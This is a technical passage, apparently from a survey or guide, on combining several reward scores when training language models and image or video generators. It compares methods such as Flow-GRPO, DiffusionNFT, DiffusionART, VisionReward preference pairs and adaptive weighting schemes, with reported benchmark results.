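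Setting weights by importance doesn't remove the imbalance, since a weight multiplies the gain. A criterion with a weight of 2 and a gain of 5 still has half the influence of one with a weight of 1 and a gain of 20. When Fan and colleagues applied the weights supplied with a dataset, the share of groups of responses ranked in exactly the right order fell in four of ten settings and rose in four. This test was unfair to the weights, however, because it defined the right order by the number of criteria each response satisfied.

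Fan and colleagues set their cap on extreme scores by sorting the scores of all responses to a prompt, on all criteria, and dividing them into a low and a high cluster. The median of the low cluster becomes the floor, and the median of the high cluster becomes the ceiling. With a floor of −6 and a ceiling of 10, for example, a score of 25 counts as 10, and no criterion can separate two responses by more than 16 points. With Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, the cap raised the share of response groups ranked in exactly the right order from 37.0% to 42.1% on a dataset with 16 criteria per prompt.

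The benefit was larger in training. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing prompts that had 31 or 32 criteria, and repeated each setup three times. On WritingBench, which scores responses from 10 to 100, the model scored 43.3 before fine-tuning, 45.8 after fine-tuning with raw scores, 48.5 with the judge's probability of "yes", and 52.2 with capped scores. Results for the same method varied by less than half a point between runs, so the differences are far too large to be training noise.

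## Updating an image generator from several scores

GRPO compares how likely a response is under the current generator with how likely it was when the generator produced it. For text, the program gets these probabilities from the tokens. A diffusion model has no equivalent calculation for an image, because it can reach the same image along countless paths through noisier versions of it, and the image's probability depends on all of them. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *DiffusionNFT* that a program can only approximate this probability, and that doing so takes a lot of computation.

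The image generator is also scored only after it finishes an image, which may take 10 to 50 denoising steps, so a low score doesn't show which step went wrong. Language generators have the same problem with tokens, but their token probabilities can be computed exactly.

Researchers have four main ways to avoid these difficulties. They can send the scorer's gradient back through the image, treat each denoising step as an action, train on noised copies of scored images, or train on preference pairs. These methods differ in which scorers they accept and in where they combine the scores.

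### Sending the scorer's gradient back through the image

When a scorer is a neural network, a program can calculate the gradient, which is how a small change to each pixel would change the score. It can then carry the gradient back through the denoising steps to the generator's parameters and adjust them to raise the score. ReFL, published in 2023 with the scorer ImageReward, is an early example. It runs most of the denoising steps, stops at a randomly chosen late step, estimates the finished image from there and sends the gradient back through that estimate.

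Stopping late saves memory, because the program must store the intermediate results of every step the gradient passes through. The gradient can also grow out of control over a long chain of steps. Zheng and colleagues point out that these methods can therefore adjust only the late steps, when little noise remains. The early steps determine most of the layout, so the approach probably suits texture and lighting better than the number of objects.

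The scorers must also be differentiable, meaning their scores change smoothly with the pixels. Preference and aesthetic models meet this requirement, but a program that counts apples doesn't, because its output jumps from two to three and doesn't show which pixels to change.

With several scorers, the usual loss is a constant minus the weighted sum of the scores. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, argue that this causes reward hacking because the constant is the same for every prompt, while the highest achievable score varies. The constant can't be the cause, since it doesn't affect the gradient. But a weighted sum has no stopping point, so if a prompt allows only modest aesthetic scores, the loss still rewards higher ones after the real improvements run out.

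Their method, PG-OT, gives each prompt its own targets:

1. Before training, the generator makes 50 images for each prompt, and the program keeps the reward vectors on the Pareto front.
2. During training, the program matches the reward vectors of new, dominated images to points on this front, so that the total squared distance is as small as possible. This kind of matching is called optimal transport.
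3. The total distance is the loss, and its gradient passes back through the scorers and the last two denoising steps.

Suppose the front contains the targets (0.9, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.9), and two new images score (0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.5). Matching each image to the nearer target gives a squared distance of 0.25 per image, while swapping the targets gives 0.37. The program therefore pushes each image towards the target with the more similar balance of scores. Nobody has to choose weights for the scores, and the push weakens as an image approaches its target.

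These targets are only as good as the untrained generator's best attempts, so a later stage replaces them with better images from the current batch. GPT-4o inspects images at intervals. If it finds early signs of reward hacking, the program removes the scorer responsible and restores an earlier version of the generator.

Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo with CLIP, HPS, and two scorers from their earlier work, ICT and HP. Only ICT and HP passed the inspections. The table shows how often a trained generator's image beat or lost to the original generator's.

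| Training | Better on ICT and HP | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 36.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 26.6% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Weighted sum, more weight on HP and HPS | 28.3% | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| PG-OT | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

PG-OT did best, but it improved all four scores for only about one image in six. The results were more encouraging when ten people compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred PG-OT's images to the untrained generator's 76% of the time, and to those from the weighted sum with more weight on HP and HPS 80% of the time. Training on that weighted sum may therefore not have improved the images at all. People preferred PG-OT's images to those from training on HP alone only 61% of the time, so much of PG-OT's advantage may come from dropping the less reliable scorers rather than from the matching.

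The extra cost is small. Computing the fronts took two hours, about 12% of the training time, and each update took 3% longer.

### Treating each denoising step as an action

In 2023, Black and colleagues introduced DDPO, which treats each denoising step as an action. The probability of each step is easy to compute because the sampler draws the next image from a bell curve centred on the model's prediction, although the probability of the finished image remains unknown. If the model predicts 0.50 for a single value in the image, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the sampler draws 0.60, then a positive advantage moves the prediction towards 0.60. Once the prediction reaches 0.52, the same draw is about 1.2 times as likely as before. This 1.2 is the ratio q in GRPO's formula, except that a real update combines thousands of such values.

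Parrot, which Lee and colleagues published in 2024, was an early method to use Pareto selection in this kind of training. It compared the reward vectors of the images in a batch and trained only on the images that no other image dominated. If four images had the same reward vectors as blue-sky responses A, B, C and D, Parrot would keep the first three and ignore the fourth.

Flow-matching models don't fit this approach directly. As *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) explains, all the randomness in their normal sampling comes from the starting noise, so the later steps have no bell curve to draw from. *Flow-GRPO* changes the step as follows:

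next image = normal next image − c × estimated noise + s × new random noise

Here c and s depend on the noise level and the size of the step. Removing some extra noise offsets the new noise, so in theory the images at every stage have the same distribution as under normal sampling. The bell curves also reduce the KL penalty to the squared distance between the two models' predictions, scaled by the amount of noise.

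Generating images takes much of the time in this kind of training, so *Flow-GRPO* uses 10 denoising steps during training and the usual 40 afterwards. Using fewer steps made the training images rougher, but it made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. Cutting the steps to five didn't reliably save more time and sometimes slowed learning.

*Flow-GRPO* reports a separate training run for each reward. On GenEval, which uses an object detector to check the contents of images, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score rose from 63% to 95%. The generator was trained on prompts for two to four objects, but its accuracy on prompts for five or six also rose, from 13% to 48%.

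The program combines the several scores before computing GRPO's advantage, then assigns the same advantage to every denoising step. Image generators therefore have the same problems of scale and overlap as language models.

Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DiffusionART*, tested a faster variant of Flow-GRPO on the video generator HunyuanVideo-13B with three rewards, weighting faithfulness to the prompt at 7, visual quality at 2 and motion quality at 1. Faithfulness rose from 1.12 to 1.67, but visual quality fell from 5.20 to 3.15 and motion quality from 1.94 to 1.87. The weighted total fell slightly, so the weights don't explain the result. The researchers were promoting a competing method, and the scores are automatic, so this is only weak evidence against Flow-GRPO.

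One proposed reason Flow-GRPO learns slowly is that, when an image scores well, the update makes every random draw along its sampling path more likely, including many that had little to do with the score. These accidental changes cancel out only over many images. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) describes a variant that keeps the normal deterministic sampling.

### Training on noised copies of scored images

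DiffusionNFT doesn't need the probabilities of steps. It adapts the original training task of flow-matching models, in which the model receives an image mixed with random noise and predicts the velocity, which is the noise minus the image. DiffusionNFT uses images from the generator itself, and their scores determine whether the model moves towards or away from them.

The program first combines each image's scores into a total and converts that total to a reward, r, between 0 and 1:

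r = 0.5 + 0.5 × clip((total − group average) / Z, −1, 1)

Z sets the scale and could be the standard deviation of the rewards. An average image gets 0.5. The loss compares two predictions with the true velocity:

loss = r × (positive prediction − true velocity)² + (1 − r) × (negative prediction − true velocity)²

The positive prediction is the old model's prediction plus β times the new model's change to it. The negative prediction subtracts the same amount. Lowering the positive prediction's error therefore moves the model in the opposite direction from lowering the negative prediction's error, unless a prediction has already passed the true velocity.

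**A worked case.** Suppose an image scores 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.7 for aesthetics, for a total of 1.6 with equal weights. The average total for the prompt is 1.3 and Z is 0.5, so r is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. For one of the values that make up the velocity, the old model predicts 2 and the true value is 3. With β = 1, the positive prediction is simply the new model's prediction, v, and the negative prediction is 4 − v. The loss is:

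0.8 × (v − 3)² + 0.2 × (1 − v)²

This loss equals 1 at the old prediction of 2 and is lowest at v = 2.6, where it is 0.64. The new model therefore moves 60% of the way towards the velocity that leads to this image. If the total were 1.0 instead, r would be 0.2 and the loss would be lowest at 1.4, equally far from 2 in the other direction. An image with an average total would leave the prediction at 2.

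The program needs only finished images and their total scores, so it can use any sampler and doesn't have to store the denoising steps. The scores can come from code or judge models as well as differentiable scorers. In tests with one reward at a time, Zheng and colleagues found the program 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO.

Any combination rule can produce the total. When Ban and colleagues used DiffusionNFT with Arena's rewards, they divided each score by its standard deviation over the whole batch. Unlike under GDPO, one point of faithfulness then counts the same for every prompt in the batch. They also set the scale so that a total one standard deviation above the group average gives r = 0.6 and only a total five standard deviations above it gives r = 1, so only the most extreme images reach the limit.

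### Five scores at once

Zheng and colleagues first trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three learned scorers, PickScore, CLIPScore and HPS v2.1. They added two automatic checks, GenEval and text accuracy, later because these require their own prompts. The table compares the result with generators trained with Flow-GRPO on a single reward.

| Generator | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore | HPS v2.1 |
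|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, guidance off | 0.24 | 0.12 | 20.51 | 0.204 |
| Untrained, guidance on | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 0.279 |
| Flow-GRPO on GenEval | 0.95 | 0.66 | 22.51 | 0.274 |
| Flow-GRPO on text accuracy | 0.66 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 0.280 |
| Flow-GRPO on PickScore | 0.54 | 0.68 | 23.50 | 0.316 |
| DiffusionNFT on five scores | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 0.331 |

Guidance is a standard technique that runs the model with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. DiffusionNFT trains and runs the generator without it, so the researchers report an improvement on GenEval from 0.24, the original generator's score without guidance. People normally use the original generator with guidance, so its score of 0.63 with guidance is the fairer starting point.

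One generator nearly matched the specialists on GenEval and text accuracy and beat the PickScore specialist on PickScore. Training on PickScore alone had lowered GenEval from 0.63 to 0.54, which is one reason a developer might want all five scores. The generator also improved on three scorers not used in its training. However, all of these results come from automatic scoring, and scorers trained on similar human preferences can share the same mistakes.

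Training an image generator on several rewards does not always improve it. Ban and colleagues applied the multi-reward recipe released with DiffusionNFT to FLUX.2-dev for 150 steps. The trained generator won only 29% of comparisons with the original when Gemini 3.5 Flash was the judge, and 40% when GPT-5.4 was. With Arena's rewards, the same algorithm produced a generator that won 64% with Gemini as the judge and also did better in human votes.

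The second generator, Ideogram 4, shows a similar pattern. Training on the Arena preference score and a text-rendering score gave a win rate of 27%, as judged by Gemini. Adding the faithfulness score and the constraint score for strict prompts raised the win rate to 55%. The update method was the same each time, so whether training helped or harmed the generator depended on the choice of scores.

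### Why DiffusionNFT can collapse

When Zheng and colleagues removed the negative prediction from DiffusionNFT's loss, the reward collapsed almost immediately. By contrast, training a language model only on its good responses often works reasonably well.

Training can also collapse if the newest version of the generator makes all the images. Zheng and colleagues therefore generate the images with a lagging copy, whose parameters are a running average of past parameters. Too little lag makes training unstable and too much makes it slow, and the best setting varies between tasks.

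Wan and colleagues offer an explanation for both problems. The velocity that the program calculates from noised copies differs slightly from the one the generator follows when it makes an image. Correcting this mismatch changes the model in a way unrelated to the reward. The positive part of the loss pulls the model towards the correction and the negative part pushes it away, so they partly cancel. But if it is already clear from a half-finished image that it will score well, the positive part outweighs the negative, and some of the pull remains.

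The lagging copy helps because the loss also pulls the model back towards that copy. When Wan and colleagues removed the pull but kept sampling from the lagging copy, training still collapsed, which supports their view that the pull matters more than the source of the images.

### DiffusionART

DiffusionART, which Wan and colleagues published in October 2026, avoids the mismatch by not using noised copies. It starts by calculating one direction for each prompt:

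direction = average of (reward − average reward) × (image − average image)

Suppose two images have rewards of 3 and 1, and a particular value is 0.8 in the first image and 0.4 in the second. The calculation gives (1 × 0.2 + (−1) × (−0.2)) / 2 = 0.2, so training should raise that value. The program scales the whole direction to a fixed size, then pushes the model's prediction in that direction at every denoising step the model took for the prompt. It makes two updates per batch, each on a different half of the data. The second update also pulls predictions back in proportion to how far the first moved them, and this pull replaces the lagging copy.

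As in DiffusionNFT, the update uses the scores only through their total. The update's fixed size keeps a scorer with large numbers from producing larger updates. However, a prompt whose images have nearly equal totals also produces as large an update as one whose images clearly differ, so small scoring errors could matter more.

The next table gives the test scores from the HunyuanVideo experiment, with the same weights of 7, 2 and 1.

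| Training | Faithfulness | Visual quality | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.12 | 5.20 | 1.94 |
| DiffusionNFT without a lagging copy | −4.48 | 5.54 | 1.84 |
| DiffusionNFT with a lagging copy | 2.10 | 6.83 | 2.68 |
| DiffusionART | 2.11 | 8.97 | 4.22 |

Without the lagging copy, DiffusionNFT ruined faithfulness, even though that score had the largest weight. DiffusionART matched the stable version of DiffusionNFT on faithfulness and beat it on the other two scores. It took 63 GPU-hours to reach a visual quality of 5.5 during training, while DiffusionNFT took 1,401.

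The advantage was smaller for images. When Wan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, PickScore, CLIPScore and HPS v2.1 together, DiffusionART was about as efficient as DiffusionNFT with a well-tuned lag. On the larger FLUX.1-dev, trained on GenEval alone, DiffusionART reached 0.97 and DiffusionNFT reached 0.85. But DiffusionNFT used settings chosen for the smaller model, so the gap shows how much it depends on tuning rather than the best score it can reach.

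DiffusionART can also learn from a scorer that only indicates which of two outputs is better. In a test on visual quality, using one pair of videos per prompt worked about as well as using four, which took 3.4 times as much computing time.

All of these results use automatic scores, and in the HunyuanVideo experiment the same model, VideoReward, provided both the training rewards and the test scores. Human comparisons would show whether the large rise in the visual quality score reflects better videos or a weakness in VideoReward.

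### Training on preference pairs

A developer can also score all the images before training and turn the scores into preference pairs. Diffusion-DPO, a method from 2023, learns from such pairs without computing a reward during training. The program adds noise to both images and measures how accurately the model being trained and the original model predict that noise. The loss is:

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^(−k × d)))

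Here d is the reduction in error on the preferred image minus the reduction on the rejected one, both relative to the original model. If the error falls by 0.10 on the preferred image and rises by 0.05 on the rejected one, d is 0.15. With k = 5, the loss is then 0.39, compared with 0.69 before training. Training therefore improves the model's reconstruction of preferred images more than its reconstruction of rejected ones.

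Developers usually pick the preferred image in a pair by its total score, so a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another. *VisionReward* also requires the preferred image to score at least as high as the other on every dimension, and discards pairs that don't meet this condition. It calculates each dimension's score from the answers to its yes/no questions.

The four blue-sky responses form six pairs. The rule keeps only the pair of B and D, because B dominates D and no other pair has a dominant response. A and C therefore drop out of training. Choosing by total score with equal weights would have kept all six pairs, including one that would train the generator to prefer D, which is mostly wrong, to C, which is too long.

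The rule therefore keeps the comparisons that don't depend on how the scores are weighted. This protects every dimension, but the pairs then contain no information about which compromise the developer wants.

*VisionReward* tested the method on SDXL, an image generator from 2023. The researchers generated eight images for each of 63,165 prompts, which gives about 1.76 million possible pairs. The rule kept 760,000 and discarded about 57%. If scores on the five dimensions were independent and never tied, it would have discarded about 94%, so they must often agree or tie. Almost every prompt still had at least one usable pair.

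For comparison, the researchers trained SDXL on similar numbers of pairs chosen by HPS v2 and by people.

| Source of the pairs | Aesthetic score | HPS v2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 5.463 | 0.282 | 22.25 |
| Human choices from Pick-a-Pic | 5.511 | 0.286 | 22.45 |
| HPS v2 | 5.599 | 0.292 | 22.58 |
| VisionReward with the rule | 5.612 | 0.289 | 22.61 |

Automatic scores differ only slightly between the generators trained on HPS v2's and VisionReward's pairs, but human annotators also preferred the images from the one trained on VisionReward's pairs. This supports the combination of scorer and rule. It doesn't show how much the rule contributed, because the HPS v2 pairs came from a different scorer.

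The researchers trained CogVideoX-5B on about 5,000 pairs of videos chosen by VisionReward's total score, with and without the rule that the preferred video must be no worse on any dimension. Of the pairs chosen without the rule, 28% violated it. Faithfulness to the prompt fell from 1.733 to 1.697 without the rule and rose to 1.766 with it. Movement fell from 0.053 to 0.034 without the rule and to 0.042 with it. The rule therefore reduced the loss of movement but didn't prevent it, perhaps because the remaining pairs still favoured stable videos over lively ones. VisionReward both chose the pairs and scored the results, so people might judge the difference otherwise.

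VisionReward also tested stricter versions of the rule, which required the preferred video to be at least as good on every narrower quality or every yes/no question. Both scored lower overall than its usual rule, which uses five to nine dimensions. The usual rule scored 4.573, compared with 4.539 for narrower qualities and 4.514 for individual questions.

### Choosing an update method

The next table compares the methods. The last column covers only the experiments with several scores described above.

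| Method | Usable scorers | Cost | Stability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient through the image | Differentiable only | High memory use, which limits training to late steps | Weighted sums are prone to reward hacking; PG-OT was more stable | Automatic scores and human comparisons |
| Flow-GRPO | Any | Many images and slow learning | Often needs a KL penalty to preserve quality and variety | Automatic scores only |
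| DiffusionNFT | Any | 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO in its developers' tests | Can collapse without a well-tuned lagging copy | Automatic scores for its original recipe; human votes with Arena's rewards |
| DiffusionART | Any, including pairwise | Similar to DiffusionNFT on images, much lower on video | Stable in the reported runs without tuning for each task | Automatic scores only |
| Pairs with VisionReward's rule | Any | Scores images once, before training | Avoids feedback from new images, but can't correct new faults | Automatic scores and human comparisons; automatic only for the rule itself |

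The scorers often narrow the choice of method. The gradient method can't use the usual programs for checking exact text or object counts. Pairs are useful when judging is slow or expensive, because the developer can reuse them for several training runs.

For a developer who can score new images throughout training, DiffusionNFT currently has the best evidence, because people preferred its images when the rewards were well chosen. DiffusionART may be cheaper and easier to tune, particularly for video, but it needs a human evaluation first. Before committing to either, a developer could train for about 100 steps and have people compare a few hundred images with the original generator's. Ban and colleagues' results suggest that 150 steps are enough to reveal a harmful set of rewards.

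## Setting the weights

A weight controls one step in calculating an update. The finished generator's behaviour also depends on how hard each quality is to improve and how often the responses differ on it. Halving a quality's weight therefore doesn't reliably halve that quality's influence, and sometimes it changes almost nothing.

### When a smaller weight changes little

NVIDIA's researchers tested this by extending the mathematics experiment in *GDPO*, with the 7-billion-parameter model and the same 4,000-token limit. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and tried four weights on length. They then repeated the runs with a conditional length reward, which a response earns only if its answer is also correct. The table shows accuracy after training with GDPO, with the share of responses over the limit in brackets.

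| Length weight | AIME, plain reward | AIME, conditional reward | Five tests, plain reward | Five tests, conditional reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.1% (0.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) | 68.8% (0.2%) | 70.4% (4.9%) |
| 0.75 | 54.4% (1.5%) | 56.0% (31.9%) | 68.7% (0.5%) | 70.4% (12.1%) |
| 0.5 | 53.8% (0.8%) | 57.7% (32.1%) | 68.6% (0.5%) | 70.8% (12.3%) |
| 0.25 | 54.7% (3.9%) | 57.7% (32.8%) | 69.3% (1.6%) | 71.2% (13.8%) |

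With the plain reward, lowering the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on AIME by about one percentage point, and the share was lower at 0.5 than at 0.75. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect, and even then only 3.9% of answers were too long, compared with 85.6% before training.

According to the researchers, the model learns to be brief first whatever the weights, because a short answer is much easier to produce than a correct one. GDPO's normalisation probably adds to this effect. Suppose half of a group of 16 responses are correct, and one of the correct ones is the only over-long response. It gets +1 for correctness and −3.87 for length, because rare failures get extreme scores. Its total is −2.87 with a length weight of 1, −1.90 with 0.75 and −0.94 with 0.5, so training discourages this long correct answer at all three weights. At 0.25, the total is +0.03,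 and training no longer discourages it.

The turning point depends on the mix of responses and is higher under GRPO, at about 0.53 for the same group. But the models trained with GRPO also changed clearly only at 0.25, so the arithmetic is only part of the explanation.

### Paying for length only when the answer is correct

With equal weights and the plain reward, a correct answer that is too long and a wrong answer that is short enough each earn 1 point. The conditional reward still gives the long correct answer 1 point but gives the short wrong answer 0, so the generator can no longer earn the length reward by stopping early without solving the problem.

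This raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, slightly above the untrained model's 55.4%, while the share of over-long answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The gain amounts to only one or two of AIME's 30 problems, but average accuracy over the five tests also rose, from 68.8% to 70.4%. GRPO's average accuracy stayed at 68.3%, although its share of over-long answers on AIME rose from 2.1% to 29.2%.

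The condition somewhat weakens control over length on hard problems. If every response to a problem is wrong, none of them can earn the length reward, so nothing discourages the longest ones. This is probably why AIME, the hardest of the five tests, had the most over-long answers.

The researchers say the condition also makes weights more predictable. The results for GRPO support this: the share of over-long answers on AIME rose steadily from 29.2% to 51.2% as the weight fell from 1 to 0.25. With GDPO, however, almost all the increase came between 1 and 0.75. A developer who wanted about 20% would have had to try weights between those two.

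Making one reward conditional on another suits any pair of qualities where the first is of little use without the second. In NVIDIA's coding experiments, a program earned the length reward only if it passed every test. An image generator could earn its aesthetic reward only for images that show what the prompt requested. The condition also makes the two scores correlated, which can cause trouble for methods such as WAS-PO that correct for overlap.

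### Four ways to choose weights

| Method | Who or what sets the trade-off | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, with trial runs | The developer | A training run for each setting | The number of settings grows quickly with the number of dimensions |
| Fitted to overall preferences | The people who compared the responses | A set of human comparisons | Rare but serious faults get little weight |
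| Adjusted during training | A formula that modifies the developer's weights | Almost none | Influence can shift away from the developer's priorities |
| Left to the user | Each user, within the developer's limits | Special training or several models | The developer has to test many trade-offs |

Trial runs are the most direct method, because the developer sees what each setting produces, but they take a lot of compute. With four dimensions, even if one weight stays at 1, trying four values for each of the other three takes 64 runs. A developer can narrow the range first by applying candidate weights to stored reward vectors and reading the highest-scoring responses. This reveals weights that favour plainly bad responses, but it doesn't show how quickly the generator will improve on each dimension, so the *GDPO* experiment needed training runs.

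Fitting weights to people's overall choices avoids the trial runs and works well for predicting which response people will prefer. But those choices may not reflect the developer's requirements. In VisionReward, for example, the fitted weights on safety were close to zero. A developer can still use fitted weights for matters of taste and set the weight on safety separately.

### Weights that change during training

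Generators learn some qualities faster than others. In a tool-calling run that *SAW* describes, correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, when the format score had only begun to rise. Several methods from 2026 therefore shift weight towards the scores that still provide a useful training signal, though they identify those scores in different ways.

**Methods based on spread.** *SAW* weights each score in proportion to its standard deviation over the batch divided by its average. This ratio is 0.33 for a yes/no score that 90% of responses pass and 1 for one that half of them pass, so the second score gets three times the weight. Adding this rule to GDPO raised tool-calling accuracy from 33.8% to 34.0% for a small model and from 35.6% to 36.6% for a larger one. Training steps took less than 3% longer. All the experiments used only two rewards.

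Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its score within the group and rescale the weights to add up to 1. They then apply these weights to separately normalised scores, as in GDPO. Normalising a score divides it by the same standard deviation, so the two steps cancel and leave:

advantage = (total − group average) / (weighted sum of the scores' standard deviations)

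The numerator is the same as in GRPO. For the blue-sky responses, DVAO gives advantages of +0.14 for A, +0.37 for B, −0.53 for C and +0.03 for D. They have the same signs as GRPO's advantages but are about a third as large. DVAO therefore leaves the developer's trade-off between raw points unchanged within a prompt, and mainly makes updates smaller when the scores conflict.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with equal weights for accuracy and length. DVAO reached an average accuracy of 42.2%, with 99.9% of answers within the length limit, compared with 39.0% and 96.4% for GRPO on the combined reward. GDPO reached only 13.4% accuracy, below the untrained model's 25.8%. Without its final batch step, but still normalising the scores separately, GDPO reached 38.8%. This suggests that the problem was the batch step or its settings in that experiment, not separate normalisation.

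**Methods based on room for improvement.** Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, reduce a weight as the score approaches its maximum. Their method, SA-MRPO, uses this rule for scores between 0 and 1:

adjusted weight = written weight × (1 − batch average)^γ

Suppose the average is 0.95 for length and 0.5 for correctness, and both have a written weight of 1. With γ = 0.75, the adjusted weights are 0.11 and 0.59, so length counts about 18% as much as correctness. With γ = 0, the method is the same as GDPO.

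The adjustment can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose a response is short but wrong, and its advantage for length is twice its disadvantage for correctness. GDPO would encourage this response, but with the averages above, SA-MRPO would discourage it for any γ above ln 2 / ln 10, or about 0.30.

*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to the criteria in a rubric. The method estimates how well the generator already satisfies a criterion by averaging its scores on that criterion, counting higher-reward responses more. It then multiplies the criterion's weight by the square of the remaining room for improvement. For three language models, the better of the method's two versions beat the best fixed weights by 1.4 to 2.5 points on average over six benchmarks.

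The improvement came mostly from hard criteria. For Qwen2.5-7B on general prompts, the pass rate on hard criteria was 47.4% with Focal Reward and 39.2% with fixed weights, while the rate on easy criteria was nearly the same. The improvement also depended on updating the weights. When Huang and colleagues calculated them once and froze them, the average over four general benchmarks fell from 48.6 to 46.0, about the same score as with equal weights.

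### Comparing the adaptive methods

Wang and colleagues compared these methods by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to solve mathematics problems correctly and briefly. The length reward was 1 for responses of up to 1,024 tokens and fell to 0 at 2,048. They adapted Focal Reward to score each response separately, because the original compares responses in pairs. The ranges are standard deviations over two or three training runs.

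| Training | Average accuracy on four tests | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| DVAO | 40.0% ± 2.2 | 508 |
| GDPO | 42.6% ± 1.0 | 487 |
| Focal Reward, adapted | 45.3% ± 2.7 | 574 |
| SAW | 47.4% ± 1.7 | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% ± 2.1 | 856 |

DVAO did worse than GDPO here, whereas Jiang and colleagues found the opposite. Each paper's own method came first in its comparison, so neither ranking is reliable until an independent group repeats the comparison.

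The most accurate methods also produced the longest answers, so much of the difference in accuracy may come from how far each method relaxed the length requirement. A smaller fixed weight on length might have the same effect, but the comparison doesn't include GDPO with a smaller weight. SA-MRPO's lead of 2.5 points over SAW is more informative because their answers were equally long, but with so few runs it could be due to chance.

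SA-MRPO also needs tuning. When Wang and colleagues raised the exponent γ from 0.25 to 1, the correctness score rose from 0.476 to 0.540 and the length score fell from 0.986 to 0.899. The developer still has to choose a trade-off, but does so by setting an exponent instead of a weight, and the exponent's effect is harder to predict.

### Whether the developer's priorities survive

Suppose a developer gives safety a weight of 2 and correctness a weight of 1. Both are yes/no scores, and at some point in training 90% of responses are safe and 50% are correct. The table shows how much safety counts relative to correctness after normalisation, assuming for simplicity that every group has the same pass rates as the batch.

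| Method | Weight on safety divided by weight on correctness |
|---|---|
| GDPO, fixed weights | 2 |
| DVAO | 1.2 |
| SAW, multiplied by the developer's weights | 0.67 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 0.60 |

DVAO's ratio of 1.2 applies to normalised scores and still makes a raw point of safety worth two points of correctness. SAW and SA-MRPO reverse the order, so correctness counts for more than safety. *SAW* recommends multiplying its weights by the developer's own to preserve priorities, and the table already includes that step. The developer's weights still have an effect but no longer determine which quality counts for more.

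This may be what the developer wants for format or length, where little remains to gain once nearly every response complies, but it is riskier for safety. If 99% of responses are safe, SA-MRPO keeps only 3% of safety's written weight, even though the remaining 1% may include the most harmful responses. The weight recovers only after unsafe responses become more common. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule does not guarantee that the generator will keep the qualities it has mastered.

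Huang and colleagues' results also raise doubts about whether a developer's initial priorities survive adjustment. They started Focal Reward once with equal weights and once with weights proposed by GPT-4o. After adjustment, the two sets of weights had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical proportions. The researchers present this as a strength because the method works without carefully chosen weights, but it would be a drawback for a developer with firm priorities. The two sets could still differ meaningfully, since even weights of 1:1 and 2:1 have a cosine similarity of 0.95. The researchers also compared average weights for groups of criteria, which could hide differences between individual criteria.

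These methods can also go wrong when a scorer is faulty. If a scorer wrongly gives zero to 30% of good responses, its average can't exceed 0.7, and SA-MRPO will treat the missing 0.3 as room for improvement. Wang and colleagues tested this by setting 30% of length rewards to zero. Correctness fell by 2.1 percentage points with SA-MRPO, 2.3 with SAW, 5.9 with GDPO and 10.2 with DVAO, nearly all of DVAO's gain from training. SA-MRPO was therefore fairly robust to the fault, although each result comes from a single run.

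Adaptive weights are most useful for requirements that need little further training once the generator meets them. Safety and other qualities that must not decline should have a fixed weight or a veto outside the adaptive rule.

### Letting the user set the weights

One user may want a brief answer and another a thorough one, so no single set of weights suits both. Training a separate generator for every set of weights would be too expensive, so researchers have developed ways to change the trade-off after training.

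**Weights in the prompt.** He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, train one language model to follow weights that the program adds to the start of the prompt. A user might ask for 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on humour. During training, the program samples weights and uses them both in the prompt and to calculate the reward, so the model learns to adjust its behaviour to the weights. They report that the method needs about the same resources as ordinary training with one reward and also works for weights that the model didn't see in training.

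The training objective combines the usual weighted sum with a penalty that applies when the average reward vector is too far from the list of weights, measured by the squared differences. For weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the penalty pulls the average scores towards 0.7 and 0.3.

In a simple game where an agent can fish or gather wood, this made a single model's results closely follow the requested mix. He and colleagues also trained separate models on fixed weighted sums, and most of those concentrated on one activity. However, the penalty can lower quality. A generator that averages 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.6 for humour exceeds the target on both, but the penalty still pushes the scores down. The method recalculates the balance between the two parts during training to limit such conflicts.

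Rewarded Soups, a 2023 method by Ramé and colleagues, trains one model for each reward and then takes a weighted average of their parameters. If a parameter is 0.20 in the helpful model and 0.40 in the humorous one, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give 0.25. The developer can produce a new mixture in moments, and it runs as fast as a single model. But the models must share an architecture, and mixing their parameters doesn't necessarily mix their behaviour in the same proportions. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and Zou, 2026) cites a study in which the method failed to produce meaningful text.

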